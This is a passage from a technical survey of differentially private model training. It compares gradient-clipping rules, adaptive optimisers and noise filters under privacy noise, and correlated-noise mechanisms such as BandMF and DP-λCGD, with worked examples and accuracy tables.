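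Automatic clipping gives short gradients almost as much weight as long ones, so with the data 0, 0 and 3 it stops at about θ = 0.01, much further from the optimum than standard clipping with C = 1. With the data −3 and 3, the constant r prevents a complete stall, but at θ = 1 the average clipped gradient is only 0.0012, while the true average is 1. Privacy noise would easily drown out such a small gradient. The convergence proof for automatic clipping assumes that gradient noise is symmetric, so it does not cover the first example.

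Xia and colleagues reduce the weight of short gradients by using

C·g / (‖g‖ + r/(‖g‖ + r)).

For C = 1 and r = 0.01, this rule rescales a gradient of length 0.01 to length 0.02, while automatic clipping rescales it to 0.5. Both rules rescale a gradient of length 1 to about 0.99. This rule also uses no extra privacy budget.

Moradi Kalarde, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Sigmoid Clipping for Balancing the Direction–Magnitude Mismatch Trade-off*, make the shape of the rule adjustable. They keep each gradient's direction and change its length from x to

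C · (2/(1 + e^(−αx)) − 1).

A small slope α scales most gradients by a similar factor, which preserves the direction of their sum but makes it shorter relative to the noise. A large α comes closer to normalising every gradient. In the paper's example, the gradients are (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.08, 0.05), and the clipping norm is 0.1. Standard clipping turns their sum 37 degrees away from its true direction. The sigmoid rule reduces this error to 22 degrees at α = 15 and about 10 degrees at α = 8, but it also shortens the sum from 0.121 to 0.104 and 0.092, respectively.

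The program adjusts α during training to lower the loss. This requires a second noisy vector at every step, which uses some of the privacy budget. If that vector's noise multiplier is ten times that of the gradients, the gradient noise has to rise by about 0.5% to compensate. The method absorbs C into the learning rate but adds a starting slope, a step size for α and the second noise multiplier as hyperparameters.

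### Clipping by layer and returning the error

Per-layer clipping applies a separate threshold C_l to each layer's part of the gradient:

g_l ← g_l · min(1, C_l/‖g_l‖).

If each layer l is clipped to its own threshold C_l, one example can change the summed gradient by at most √(ΣC_l²). With L layers and C_l = C/√L, this limit equals C, so the noise and the privacy guarantee are the same as for standard clipping with threshold C. Suppose C = 1 and an example's gradient in a two-layer network has length 3 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second. Standard clipping shrinks these to 1.0 and 0.033, while per-layer clipping gives 0.71 and 0.1. The second layer's gradient is unchanged, but the balance between layers shifts. Group-wise clipping does the same for larger blocks of parameters. Both methods still require choosing C, and setting the thresholds separately means choosing one for every layer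 or group. Per-layer clipping is practical because software can clip each layer's gradients as soon as it has computed them.

Error feedback targets the bias directly. Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private SGD without Clipping Bias*, store what clipping removes and return it gradually. With e as the stored error, each step computes

v = average of clip(gᵢ, C₁) + clip(e, C₂), and then e ← e + average of gᵢ − v,

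and moves the parameters against v plus noise. With the data 0, 0 and 3 and both thresholds at 1, training without noise can now settle at the true optimum. There the clipped average is 1/3, the stored error is −1/3, and the two cancel.

But e contains information from unclipped gradients, so protecting it requires more noise than ordinary DP-SGD does, as Xu and colleagues point out. Error feedback also adds a second clipping norm. It makes most sense when bias reduces accuracy more than noise does.

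### Measured differences in accuracy

Moradi Kalarde and colleagues compared five rules over five runs each. SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive, and QNLI whether a sentence answers a question. For these two tasks they fine-tuned a pretrained language model, RoBERTa. The figures are average test accuracies in per cent:

| Task | ε | Standard | Quantile | Automatic | Xia and colleagues | Adaptive sigmoid |
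|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 98.11 | 98.13 | 98.04 | 98.12 | 98.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3 | 86.27 | 86.28 | 86.20 | 86.35 | 86.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 61.49 | 61.53 | 61.21 | 61.93 | 62.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 8 | 62.02 | 62.07 | 61.44 | 62.30 | 64.65 |
| SST-2 | 3 | 87.43 | 87.46 | 87.18 | 87.48 | 88.44 |
| QNLI | 3 | 84.32 | 84.36 | 84.51 | 84.58 | 84.92 |

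Quantile clipping is within 0.05 points of standard clipping in every row, and automatic clipping is slightly worse in every row except QNLI. Adaptive sigmoid clipping has the highest accuracy in every row. Its lead was statistically significant on both text tasks and on four of the six image tasks, two of which used photographs of faces and are not in the table. It gained 2.6 points on ImageNette but only one point on CIFAR-10, where its 62.5% is still well below the 67.0% that Tramèr and Boneh reached at the same ε with a linear classifier on fixed features.

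Bu and colleagues had reported that automatic clipping matched or beat the best earlier results. Bao and Bindschaedler retested it over three runs at ε = 8:

| Dataset | Standard clipping | Automatic clipping | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 98.14% | 0.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.65% | 86.72% | 0.75 |

Three runs are too few to show that the rules are equally good. By Bao and Bindschaedler's rule of thumb, reliably detecting an effect as small as the one on MNIST would take about 330 runs. But results varied by only 0.1 to 0.4 points between runs, so a gain of a full point would probably have been visible. Bao and Bindschaedler conclude that clipping methods in general bring "little improvement". They did not test adaptive sigmoid clipping, which is the strongest candidate for an exception and still needs an independent retest.

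### Whether fewer tuning runs justify a new rule

Automatic clipping can be worthwhile even if it doesn't raise accuracy, because its main purpose is to reduce the amount of tuning. When Bu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa at ε = 3, testing five learning rates with five values of the clipping threshold C took 25 runs per task, while automatic clipping took only five. Their results also allow a comparison with fixing C at 0.1 and tuning only the learning rate.

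| Task | Standard, best of 25 runs | Standard with C = 0.1, best of 5 | Automatic, best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.7% | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| QNLI | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| MNLI | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.0% |

Automatic clipping saves four-fifths of the runs with almost no loss of accuracy. But fixing C at a small value saves just as many and does as well on two of the three tasks. On the third, SST-2, it scores 0.7 points lower, but this difference is between single entries in the grid and could easily be chance. The evidence therefore supports not tuning C more strongly than it supports any particular replacement. Automatic clipping is still a reasonable default because the user doesn't have to guess which values of C are small for a new network.

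The case that quantile clipping saves tuning is weaker, because its own settings may need a search. Estimating C from more detailed information could avoid this. *DC-SGD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a private histogram of gradient norms and sets C from it, which uses some of the privacy budget but removes C from the search. The paper reports up to ninefold faster tuning and, with the same privacy budget for tuning, a 10.62% improvement in accuracy on CIFAR-10. A gain that large is plausible when every trial on private data uses some of the privacy budget, but it depends on how much of that budget ordinary DP-SGD uses to search for C. Comparison with a baseline that uses a small fixed C would be a harder test.

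## Adaptive optimisers and noise filtering

DP-SGD clips gradients and then adds noise, and the optimiser uses the resulting noisy gradient g̃ to update the parameters. Any further computation on a private result stays private, a property called post-processing. An optimiser can therefore rescale noisy gradients, average them over many steps or discard parts of them, with the same σ and ε as plain DP-SGD. Because this holds for every existing update rule, the choice between them depends on how well each one trains a model with gradients that are largely noise.

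### What noise does to Adam

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square (the second moment):

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g̃ and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g̃².

It then updates θ ← θ − η·m/√v, apart from small corrections. If a parameter's gradient is steady, m/√v is close to 1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size, so parameters with small, steady gradients move about as fast as those with large ones. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the ratio is close to 0.

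Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer (2023), in *DP-AdamBC*, showed how privacy noise undoes this scaling. The noise averages out in m, but its square is always positive and does not average out in v. With ḡ for the average clipped gradient before noise,

E[v] = E[ḡ²] + s², where s = σC/B.

When s² is much larger than E[ḡ²] for every parameter, Adam divides every entry of m by about the same number, s. DP-Adam then becomes DP-SGD with momentum, which follows a running average of the gradients.

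Tang and colleagues measured this on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With B = 256, C = 0.1 and σ = 0.4, s² is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. After 10,000 steps, the median second moment was 4 × 10⁻¹³ without noise and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ with it, about 60,000 times larger. DP-SGD with momentum and a matching learning rate had almost the same training curve as DP-Adam. In another test, they added a constant to v but no noise to the gradients. Performance fell as the constant grew, so losing the scaling does harm even without gradient noise.

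### Subtracting the noise variance

Since σ, C and B are known, the optimiser can subtract the bias. DP-AdamBC replaces the ratio m/√v by

m / √max(v − s², c),

where c is a small floor that prevents division by zero or by the root of a negative number. Take two parameters with steady gradients of 0.3 and 3, measured in units of s. The average updates, before multiplying by the learning rate, are:

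| Gradient | Adam without noise | DP-Adam | DP-AdamBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3/√(0.09 + 1) = 0.29 | 0.3/√0.09 = 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/√(9 + 1) = 0.95 | 3/√9 = 1 |

No single learning rate could repair the DP-Adam column, because the first parameter needs a larger increase than the second.

The correction is limited because v is a noisy estimate. With β₂ = 0.999, v fluctuates by about 3% of s² even after long averaging, so a gradient smaller than roughly a fifth of s can't be distinguished from the error. Most gradients in the SNLI run were far smaller than that, and at least half of the corrected second moments were at the floor c. DP-AdamBC still divides by a constant for those parameters, so it restores Adam's behaviour only where the gradients are relatively large.

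The measured gains are correspondingly mixed. Tang and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately for each ε and averaged five runs. The text models started from a pretrained BERT with its last layers reset, and the other models started from random weights:

| Task | ε | DP-SGD | DP-Adam | DP-AdamBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1 | 48.0% | 44.7% | 45.2% |
| SNLI | 7 | 51.0% | 52.6% | 56.1% |
| QNLI | 7 | 58.3% | 61.2% | 62.8% |
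| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 52.4% | 51.9% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 65.3% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Citation network | 3 | 45.4% | 46.6% | 50.5% |
| Citation network | 12 | 54.2% | 54.0% | 53.8% |

The correction adds 3.5 points on SNLI at ε = 7 but almost nothing at ε = 1, where plain DP-SGD is best. DP-SGD is also best on CIFAR-10 at every ε tested. Tang and colleagues recommend DP-AdamBC for tasks on which Adam beats SGD without privacy, mostly language tasks. This advice is sensible, but DP-SGD is also worth trying when ε is strict.

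### Averaging before squaring

Another way to reduce the noise bias in v is to average the gradients before squaring them. The average of k noisy gradients has noise variance s²/k, so its square has a bias of only s²/k. The resulting v is out of date, but Li, Zaheer and colleagues found in non-private tests that an optimiser that reused an old v trained almost as well as one that updated it at every step (*Differentially Private Adaptive Optimization with Delayed Preconditioners*, 2022). Shampoo, a non-private optimiser, had already reused old statistics in this way to save computation.

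Their method, DP², alternates between two phases:

1. Take k ordinary DP-SGD steps and add up the noisy gradients.
2. Divide the sum by k, square each entry and use the result to update v.
3. For the next k steps, keep v fixed. Divide each example's gradient by √v plus a small constant, clip it, add noise and update the parameters.

The privacy guarantee is the same as for DP-SGD. The third step changes the gradients before clipping, so it is not pure post-processing, but v depends only on gradients that are already private, and each example still contributes one vector of length at most C.

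The order in the third step matters. If the optimiser divided by √v after adding noise, a parameter with √v = 0.01 would receive 100 times the noise. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, this order did much worse. With σ of 1 on the two text tasks and 0.5 on MovieLens (film ratings), and batches of 64, the results were:

| Task | DP-SGD | Private RMSProp | DP² | RMSProp without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
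| IMDB, accuracy | 68.7% | 71.3% | 81.5% | 87% |
| Stack Overflow posts, accuracy | 33.0% | 32.8% | 39.1% | 62% |
| MovieLens, squared error (lower is better) | 3.02 | 2.96 | 2.78 | 0.88 |

RMSProp is essentially Adam without the running average m. DP² closed about 70% of the gap to non-private RMSProp on IMDB, but only about 20% on Stack Overflow and 11% on MovieLens. On IMDB it nearly matched a method that estimates the scaling from public data (82.6%).

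These were simple models, on tasks chosen because adaptive scaling helps with them. When Tang and colleagues tried DP² on BERT, training became unstable at the switches between phases and accuracy was poor. DP² also has more settings to tune, since it needs a value for k and separate learning rates and clipping norms for the two phases.

### Error and speed as ε shrinks

*Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader explanation of when adaptive optimisers help. It approximates training by a stochastic differential equation, in which the parameters drift continuously towards lower loss while noise perturbs them. It compares DP-SGD with DP-SignSGD, which moves every parameter by a fixed amount, θ ← θ − η·sign(g̃). DP-SignSGD is rarely used in practice, but it is a simple stand-in for Adam.

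A model with one parameter θ and loss ½θ² illustrates why the results occur. Its gradient is θ, and the noise s is proportional to 1/ε.

- In DP-SGD, each step shrinks θ by ηθ on average, whatever the noise. It also adds noise of size ηs. The two effects balance when the average of θ² is about ηs²/2.
- In DP-SignSGD, heavy noise makes the sign only slightly more often right than wrong. Its average is about 0.8θ/s, so θ shrinks more slowly as s grows. But the random part of each step never exceeds η, and the balance comes at about ηs/1.6.

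Halving ε doubles s. DP-SGD then learns at the same speed but ends with four times the error, while DP-SignSGD learns half as fast and ends with twice the error. If DP-SGD also halves its learning rate, it too learns half as fast and ends with twice the error. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues prove bounds with the same pattern for models with many parameters:

| | DP-SGD | DP-SignSGD |
|---|---|---|
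| Speed with fixed settings | independent of ε | proportional to ε |
| Remaining error with fixed settings | proportional to 1/ε² | proportional to 1/ε |
| Best learning rate when retuned | proportional to ε | independent of ε |
| Remaining error when retuned | proportional to 1/ε | proportional to 1/ε |

With fixed settings, there is an ε below which DP-SignSGD does better than DP-SGD. Larger batches lower this threshold, and if gradients vary enough between examples, DP-SignSGD is better at every ε. In logistic regression on IMDB, the measured threshold fell from 1.12 with batches of 48 to 0.785 with batches of 80. The paper's formula is less useful for predicting the exact threshold, because it omits constants and uses the same η for both methods, even though the same η gives them very different step sizes.

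The experiments covered a simple quadratic loss and logistic regression on IMDB and Stack Overflow. They confirmed the scaling in the table, and DP-Adam behaved like DP-SignSGD. After retuning, all three optimisers reached similar losses. DP-SGD fell behind at small ε only until the search was widened to include smaller learning rates. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues suspect that too narrow a search also explains some earlier reports that DP-SGD deteriorates faster under strict privacy, including one in the DP² experiments.

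This also makes DP-Adam's loss of per-parameter scaling look less harmful, because DP-Adam still adapts to the overall noise level. When noise dominates, it divides by s, which is proportional to 1/ε, so its effective learning rate shrinks in proportion to ε, as DP-SGD's should. In practice, this means fewer tuning runs. There is weaker evidence that it improves accuracy after careful tuning. The theory has been tested only on simple models, but earlier work on fine-tuning large language models also found that well-tuned DP-SGD and DP-Adam perform equally well.

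### Low-pass filters

Adam rescales gradients across parameters. Filters instead use the way gradients change over time. With small learning rates, the true gradient changes slowly from step to step, while the privacy noise is drawn afresh each time. In the language of signal processing, the gradient is a low-frequency signal and the noise is spread evenly over all frequencies. Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *DOPPLER*, therefore pass the noisy gradients through a low-pass filter,

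m_t = −Σ a_j·m_{t−j} + Σ b_j·g̃_{t−j},

and update the parameters with m_t. The first sum runs over past outputs, and the second over the current and past noisy gradients. Momentum is the special case m_t = 0.9m_{t−1} + 0.1g̃_t. One of DOPPLER's filters is

m_t = (9m_{t−1} + g̃_t + g̃_{t−1})/11.

This filter cuts the standard deviation of the noise in a single update by a factor of √11, or about 3.3. But the weights that a noisy gradient receives over all later steps add up to 1, so all of its noise eventually enters the parameters, spread over more steps. With a very small learning rate, the final error is therefore almost the same as without a filter. A filter helps more at higher learning rates, where large jumps between steps would otherwise destabilise training.

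Zhang and colleagues report accuracy gains of 3 to 10 percentage points over the same optimisers without the filter, mainly when training image models from scratch. Ordinary momentum would probably provide part of that gain. On CIFAR-10, a filter that uses one previous step was enough, and a second-order filter smoothed too much and slowed early training. Fine-tuning benefited less, with a pretrained image model gaining under 1 point on CIFAR-10. RoBERTa at ε = 3 rose from 82.4% to 83.6% on MNLI, a sentence-comparison task like SNLI, but the improvement over an earlier published DP-Adam result was not significant.

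The filter must store one extra number per parameter for every past output and past gradient it uses. Its coefficients also need tuning, because the best ones depend on how quickly the true gradient changes.

### Predicting the next gradient

Averaging also introduces lag, because old gradients are out of date. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, reduces this lag by predicting the next value before it averages. For gradients, the prediction is the old estimate plus the change expected from the latest parameter update. The filter then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new noisy measurement.

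The full method would need the matrix of second derivatives, with d² entries for d parameters. Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *DiSK*, replace it with a difference between two gradients. In the simplest version, the program computes each example's gradient at the current parameters θ_t and at the previous ones θ_{t−1}, and combines them into

hᵢ = [∇fᵢ(θ_t) − (1 − κ)∇fᵢ(θ_{t−1})] / κ,

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the new measurement. It clips each hᵢ to length C, averages them, adds noise to get h̃, and updates

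m_t = (1 − κ)m_{t−1} + κh̃.

Suppose κ = 0.1, the estimate is correct at 10, and the true gradient then falls to 9. Ordinary averaging gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9. In DiSK, h is (9 − 0.9 × 10)/0.1 = 0, so without clipping or noise the new estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0 = 9, which matches the true gradient.

DiSK changes the input to the clipping step, so unlike DOPPLER it is not pure post-processing. The usual accountant still applies, as it does for DP². The second gradient can double the computation. DiSK also stores m and the last change in the parameters, so it needs at most twice the memory of DP-SGD or 1.5 times that of DP-Adam.

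The paper proves that DiSK improves on DP-SGD's convergence bound by a constant factor, but the proof assumes that C is large enough that no hᵢ is clipped. In the worst case, hᵢ is (2 − κ)/κ times as long as an ordinary gradient, or 19 times at κ = 0.1. Raising C that far would multiply the noise by 19 and could cancel the advantage, so the evidence for DiSK is mainly experimental. In practice, hᵢ is usually much shorter because an example's gradients at two nearby points tend to be similar.

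At ε = 8, DiSK raised a five-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63% to 75%, and a 16-layer Wide-ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 21% to 42%. The CIFAR-100 gain is the largest for any optimiser change discussed here, but both baselines were low. De and colleagues had already reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 with a larger network and their other techniques, and DP-Mix had reached 40.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, DiSK reached 36.9%. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an earlier best of 33.6%, but Sander and colleagues had reported 39.2% in 2022. The CIFAR-100 result suggests that DiSK can provide much of the same benefit as augmentation. It is still unclear whether combining the two would improve accuracy further.

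The gains are again smaller in fine-tuning. On MNLI, DiSK raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0% at ε = 1 and from 83.2% to 84.8% at ε = 6.7. Accuracy without privacy was 87.6%.

### Random projections and Muon

Optimisers can also exploit structure within a layer. The gradient for a layer's weights is a matrix, and in non-private training a few directions usually account for most of it. GaLore, a non-private method, keeps only those directions so that Adam needs less memory. Mulrooney, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection* that clipping and noise spread the gradient more evenly across directions, so the strongest directions in the noisy gradient are a poor guide to those in the true gradient. When they trained image models from scratch, a direct private version of GaLore did much worse than DP-Adam.

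DP-GRAPE picks the directions at random, which requires neither public data nor private information. For a layer with an m × n gradient G, it draws a random m × r matrix P, where r is much smaller than m, and computes R = PᵀG for each example. It clips these smaller matrices, adds noise, runs Adam on the result, and uses P to convert Adam's output into a full-sized update. The program can recreate each layer's P from a random seed instead of storing it.

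DP-GRAPE adds noise to fewer numbers, but this does not reduce the harm from noise. With a plain SGD update, multiplying by P restores the noise to about its original total length, and the projection adds some random error of its own. The method's theoretical guarantee therefore depends on d, N and ε in the same way as DP-SGD's. Its benefit is lower memory use, which allows larger models to fit on a given machine. Mulrooney and colleagues report accuracy similar to DP-Adam's, with 24.4 GB of memory instead of 78.1 GB when fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large. They also fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter model, for which DP-Adam ran out of memory.

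Muon, a newer optimiser for large networks, keeps every direction in the gradient but changes their relative strengths. It writes a layer's averaged gradient as USVᵀ, where S holds the strength of each direction, and replaces it with UVᵀ, which gives all directions equal strength. Shampoo does the same if it uses only the current gradient. Equalising the strengths could hurt accuracy in private training, because it amplifies the weakest directions most and these consist mainly of noise. The optimiser in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* was still more accurate than DP-SGD in the ImageNet comparison mentioned earlier.

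## Noise that partly cancels between steps

Correlated-noise methods change the noise that DP-SGD adds, whereas optimisers and filters can only process it afterwards. At each step, the program subtracts part of the noise it added earlier.

This helps because the trained parameters depend on the sum of all the noisy gradients. With plain SGD and a fixed learning rate, the parameters after t steps are

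θ_t = θ₀ − η(g̃₁ + g̃₂ + … + g̃_t),

so they contain the running total of the noise so far, multiplied by η. If the noise at each step is independent and has variance 1, the total has variance 100 after 100 steps. Noise that partly cancels can be larger at every single step and still leave a smaller total.

Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, compare independent and correlated noise over 40 steps of gradient descent on a simple linear loss. At the same privacy level, correlated noise raised the typical error in a single gradient from 1.10 to 1.70 but lowered the typical error in the running total from 6.02 to 2.34.

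### The strategy matrix

Let the rows of a matrix G be the sums of clipped gradients at each of n steps, and let the rows of Z be independent Gaussian noise. DP-SGD releases G + Z. Correlated-noise methods release

G + C⁻¹Z,

where C is an n × n matrix, called the strategy matrix. In this formula C is not the clipping norm, which we can take to be 1. The matrix has only zeros above its diagonal, so the noise at each step uses only current and earlier draws. Setting C to the identity matrix I gives DP-SGD.

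To see how private this is, we can multiply the release by C, which gives CG + Z. Anyone who knows C can convert one form into the other, so both reveal the same information. The noise in CG + Z is independent, so the standard analysis of Gaussian noise applies once we know how much one example can change CG. If each example is used once, at step t, it changes CG by at most the length of column t of C. The sensitivity is therefore the length of the longest column, which is 1 for C = I, and the noise has to grow in proportion to it.

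The simplest useful case subtracts a fraction λ of the previous draw, so the noise at step t is z_t − λz_{t−1}. The first column of C is then 1, λ, λ² and so on. Suppose there are 100 steps, λ = 0.9, each example is used once, and there is no privacy amplification. Two factors determine the variance of the summed noise:

- **Cancellation.** Every draw except the last is added once and then subtracted 0.9 times, which leaves a tenth of it. The variance of the sum is 1 + 99 × 0.1² = 1.99.
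- **Sensitivity.** The squared length of the first column is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26, so the variance of each draw has to be 5.26 times as large.

The product is about 10.5, compared with 100 for DP-SGD at the same ε, so the standard deviation of the noise in the final parameters falls from 10 to 3.2. But the noise at a single step has variance (1 + 0.81) × 5.26 = 9.5, so each gradient is about three times as noisy as in DP-SGD.

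Cancelling all the earlier noise (λ = 1) would not work. Each running total would contain only the latest noise draw. An example used at the first step is part of all 100 running totals, so an attacker would see it 100 times with fresh noise each time. The variance of each draw would then have to be 100 times larger, which would remove the entire gain.

With the best λ, which is about 1 − 1/√n, the variance of the total grows in proportion to √n instead of n. Pillutla and colleagues show that better matrices reduce this growth to a power of ln n. A low-pass filter applied after the noise is added doesn't reduce the growth, because it only delays the noise.

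### Using each example more than once

Most training runs last several epochs, so each example is used more than once and its columns of C add up. At λ = 0.9, a single use gives a squared sensitivity of 5.3. Two uses far apart double this to 10.5, because their columns barely overlap. Two consecutive uses raise it to 20, because their columns overlap almost completely. Correlated noise therefore works best when uses of the same example are far apart.

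At the opposite extreme, full batches use every example at all 100 steps. The squared sensitivity of DP-SGD is then 100, and the summed noise has variance 100 × 100 = 10,000. Correlating the noise with λ = 0.9 raises the squared sensitivity to about 8,600 and the variance to 8,600 × 1.99, or about 17,000.

*DP-λCGD* (Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) proves that λ = 0 is the best choice in this family with full batches. In its experiments, the best λ fell as batches grew, but rose with the number of epochs when the batch size was fixed. The benefits of large batches and correlated noise are therefore not additive. Correlation is most useful when there is too little compute for very large batches.

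### From trees to banded matrices

Peter Kairouz and colleagues introduced correlated noise to private training in 2021 with DP-FTRL. It uses tree aggregation, which adds noise to sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps. The sum of the first 100 gradients consists of blocks of 64, 32 and 4, so it contains three noise draws instead of 100. Each gradient belongs to as many as seven blocks, so each draw needs seven times the variance. The total variance is 3 × 7 = 21, about twice as much as in the λ = 0.9 example but far below the 100 for independent noise.

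In 2022, Sergey Denisov and colleagues replaced the fixed tree with a matrix C found by numerical optimisation. The optimisation usually minimises the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the running totals, averaged over all steps and scaled by the noise needed for privacy. Later work extended the method to several epochs. But a general matrix needs every earlier noise draw at every step, and storing these draws takes about 4 terabytes for a billion-parameter model trained for 1,000 steps.

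Banded matrix factorisation (BandMF, 2023) allows non-zero entries only on the diagonal of C and the b − 1 diagonals below it. The program can then compute the new noise from a fresh draw and the last b − 1 noise vectors. With b = 32, storing those vectors takes 124 gigabytes for the same model. Buffered linear Toeplitz matrices (BLTs, 2024) need only four or five stored vectors. Each is a running total of past noise that fades at its own rate, and together they approximate the effect of storing many more past noise vectors. "Toeplitz" means that the entries along each diagonal of C are equal, so the same cancellation rule applies at every step.

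DP-λCGD uses the z_t − λz_{t−1} rule, with λ as a hyperparameter, and regenerates the previous noise vector instead of storing it. A pseudorandom generator always gives the same numbers from the same starting state, so the program saves that small state. At the next step, it recreates the previous draw, subtracts λ times that draw and adds a new one. For the larger models that Kalinin and colleagues tested, this took less than 2% longer than DP-SGD. Storing the noise in the computer's main memory and copying it to the graphics processor took up to 78% longer.

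This shortcut is inefficient for BandMF and BLTs, because their noise at every step depends on draws going back to the first. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) extends the idea to rules that use several recent draws, with a parameter γ that controls how strongly the noise cancels. The shortcut relies on the fast random-number generators in machine-learning software, which are not cryptographically secure, but ordinary DP-SGD usually has the same weakness.

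### Fitting the correlation to the loss

Noise added at one step changes where the next gradient is computed, and that gradient may push the parameters back. RMSE leaves out this correction and counts the noise in full until something cancels it. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature μ and learning rate η, each step multiplies an earlier error by 1 − ημ. If ημ = 0.1, noise shrinks to 12% of its original size after 20 steps, so cancelling it then would raise the sensitivity for little benefit. Cancelling is worthwhile in flat directions, where the noise stays.

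Gu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature*, use this effect in a method called NoiseCurve, which chooses a banded C that minimises the expected final loss, given the curvature in each direction. Measuring curvature on the private data would use some of the privacy budget, so they estimate it from unlabelled public data to which they assign random labels. The public data does not have to closely resemble the private data, since house numbers, chest X-rays and ordinary photographs gave very similar curvatures. The calculation is still too computationally demanding for models with billions of parameters.

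### Combining correlation with random batches

Random batches make correlated noise harder to analyse. The usual accountants for DP-SGD require independent steps. With correlated noise, using an example at one step affects several rows of CG, so the outputs at those steps depend on one another. An exact calculation has to consider every possible set of steps that could use the example, and Poisson subsampling over n steps allows 2ⁿ such sets.

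BandMF originally avoided this problem with cyclic Poisson sampling. The program divides the dataset into b groups and draws each batch from one group in turn. Two uses of an example are then at least b steps apart and never affect the same row, so the ordinary DP-SGD analysis applies. But each batch comes from a pool b times smaller, so each example in that pool is b times as likely to be included, which weakens the amplification.

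Dong and Ganesh (2026), in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling*, use a less restrictive rule, sampling each batch from all examples except those in the previous b − 1 batches. They applied it to a production model, whose purpose is confidential, with 14.7 million examples, batches of about 1,800 and b = 256. Cyclic sampling draws each batch from 57,600 examples and includes each with probability 3.1%, while b-min-sep sampling draws from about 14.3 million and includes each with probability 0.013%. At ε = 10, switching to b-min-sep sampling reduced the required σ by 25%, from 0.627 to 0.47.

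They compute the privacy guarantee by simulation, known as Monte Carlo accounting:

1. Simulate when one example is used, and add the noise to get an output y.
2. Compute the ratio of y's probability with the example to its probability without it.
3. Repeat many times. The logarithm of the ratio is the privacy loss, and δ follows from its simulated values as in a PLD accountant.
4. Repeat the check with the example absent in step 1 and the ratio inverted, and use the larger δ.

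Step 2 still seems to require a sum over an enormous number of patterns. Dong and Ganesh avoid it by working backwards from the last step. Let f_t be the ratio for the outputs from step t onwards, for an example that is free to enter at step t. Then

f_t = (1 − p)·f_{t+1} + p·ℓ_t·f_{t+b},

where p is the probability of entering and ℓ_t is the ratio for the b outputs that change if the example enters. The first term covers the case in which it stays out, and the second the case in which it enters and has to wait b steps. The recursion needs only about n calculations.

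A simulated δ has sampling error, so the procedure adds a safety margin and needs slightly more noise than an exact proof would. It also needs more than 1/δ simulations. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026), which calculates the guarantee without simulation, points out that proving δ = 10⁻⁸ by simulation takes 100,000 times as much work as proving δ = 10⁻³. For the production model, Dong and Ganesh needed 300 processor-days for each noise level they checked, which they considered little computation compared with the training.

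McKenna and Ganesh (2026), in *Better Batches, Better Privacy*, made the simulation faster and the sampling more even. Their program runs on a graphics processor and can check one noise level at δ = 10⁻⁵ in about 14 seconds. Their sampling scheme uses each example exactly K times, at random steps at least b apart, whereas under b-min-sep sampling the number of uses varies. They compared the methods for 1,024 steps and four uses per example, choosing C for each method. These are the RMSE values relative to cyclic Poisson sampling:

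| ε | No random sampling | Cyclic Poisson | b-min-sep | Exactly K uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

At ε = 1, giving up random sampling raises the error by 75%. At ε = 8, random and cyclic sampling give the same error, but the newer schemes reduce the error by 35% to 42%.

### Accuracy compared with DP-SGD

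Gu and colleagues compared DP-SGD, BandMF and NoiseCurve over six runs each. The chest X-ray scores are AUC, and the others are accuracies. The X-ray and MNLI models were pretrained.

| Task | ε | DP-SGD | BandMF | NoiseCurve | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 1 | 48.7% | 49.2% | 49.8% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 2 | 51.8% | 52.2% | 54.1% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 5 | 54.6% | 55.4% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
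| Chest X-rays | 5 | 58.2% | 59.3% | 62.6% | 73.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 8 | 59.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 73.6% |
| MNLI | 2 | 46.2% | 50.7% | 53.9% | 83.7% |
| MNLI | 5 | 54.7% | 63.8% | 67.2% | 83.7% |
| MNLI | 8 | 63.8% | 69.6% | 73.4% | 83.7% |

On CIFAR-10, BandMF gains less than a point over DP-SGD, and NoiseCurve's lead grows from 1.1 points at ε = 1 to 3.4 at ε = 5. With a larger network on the same dataset, the three methods do not differ significantly at ε = 1.

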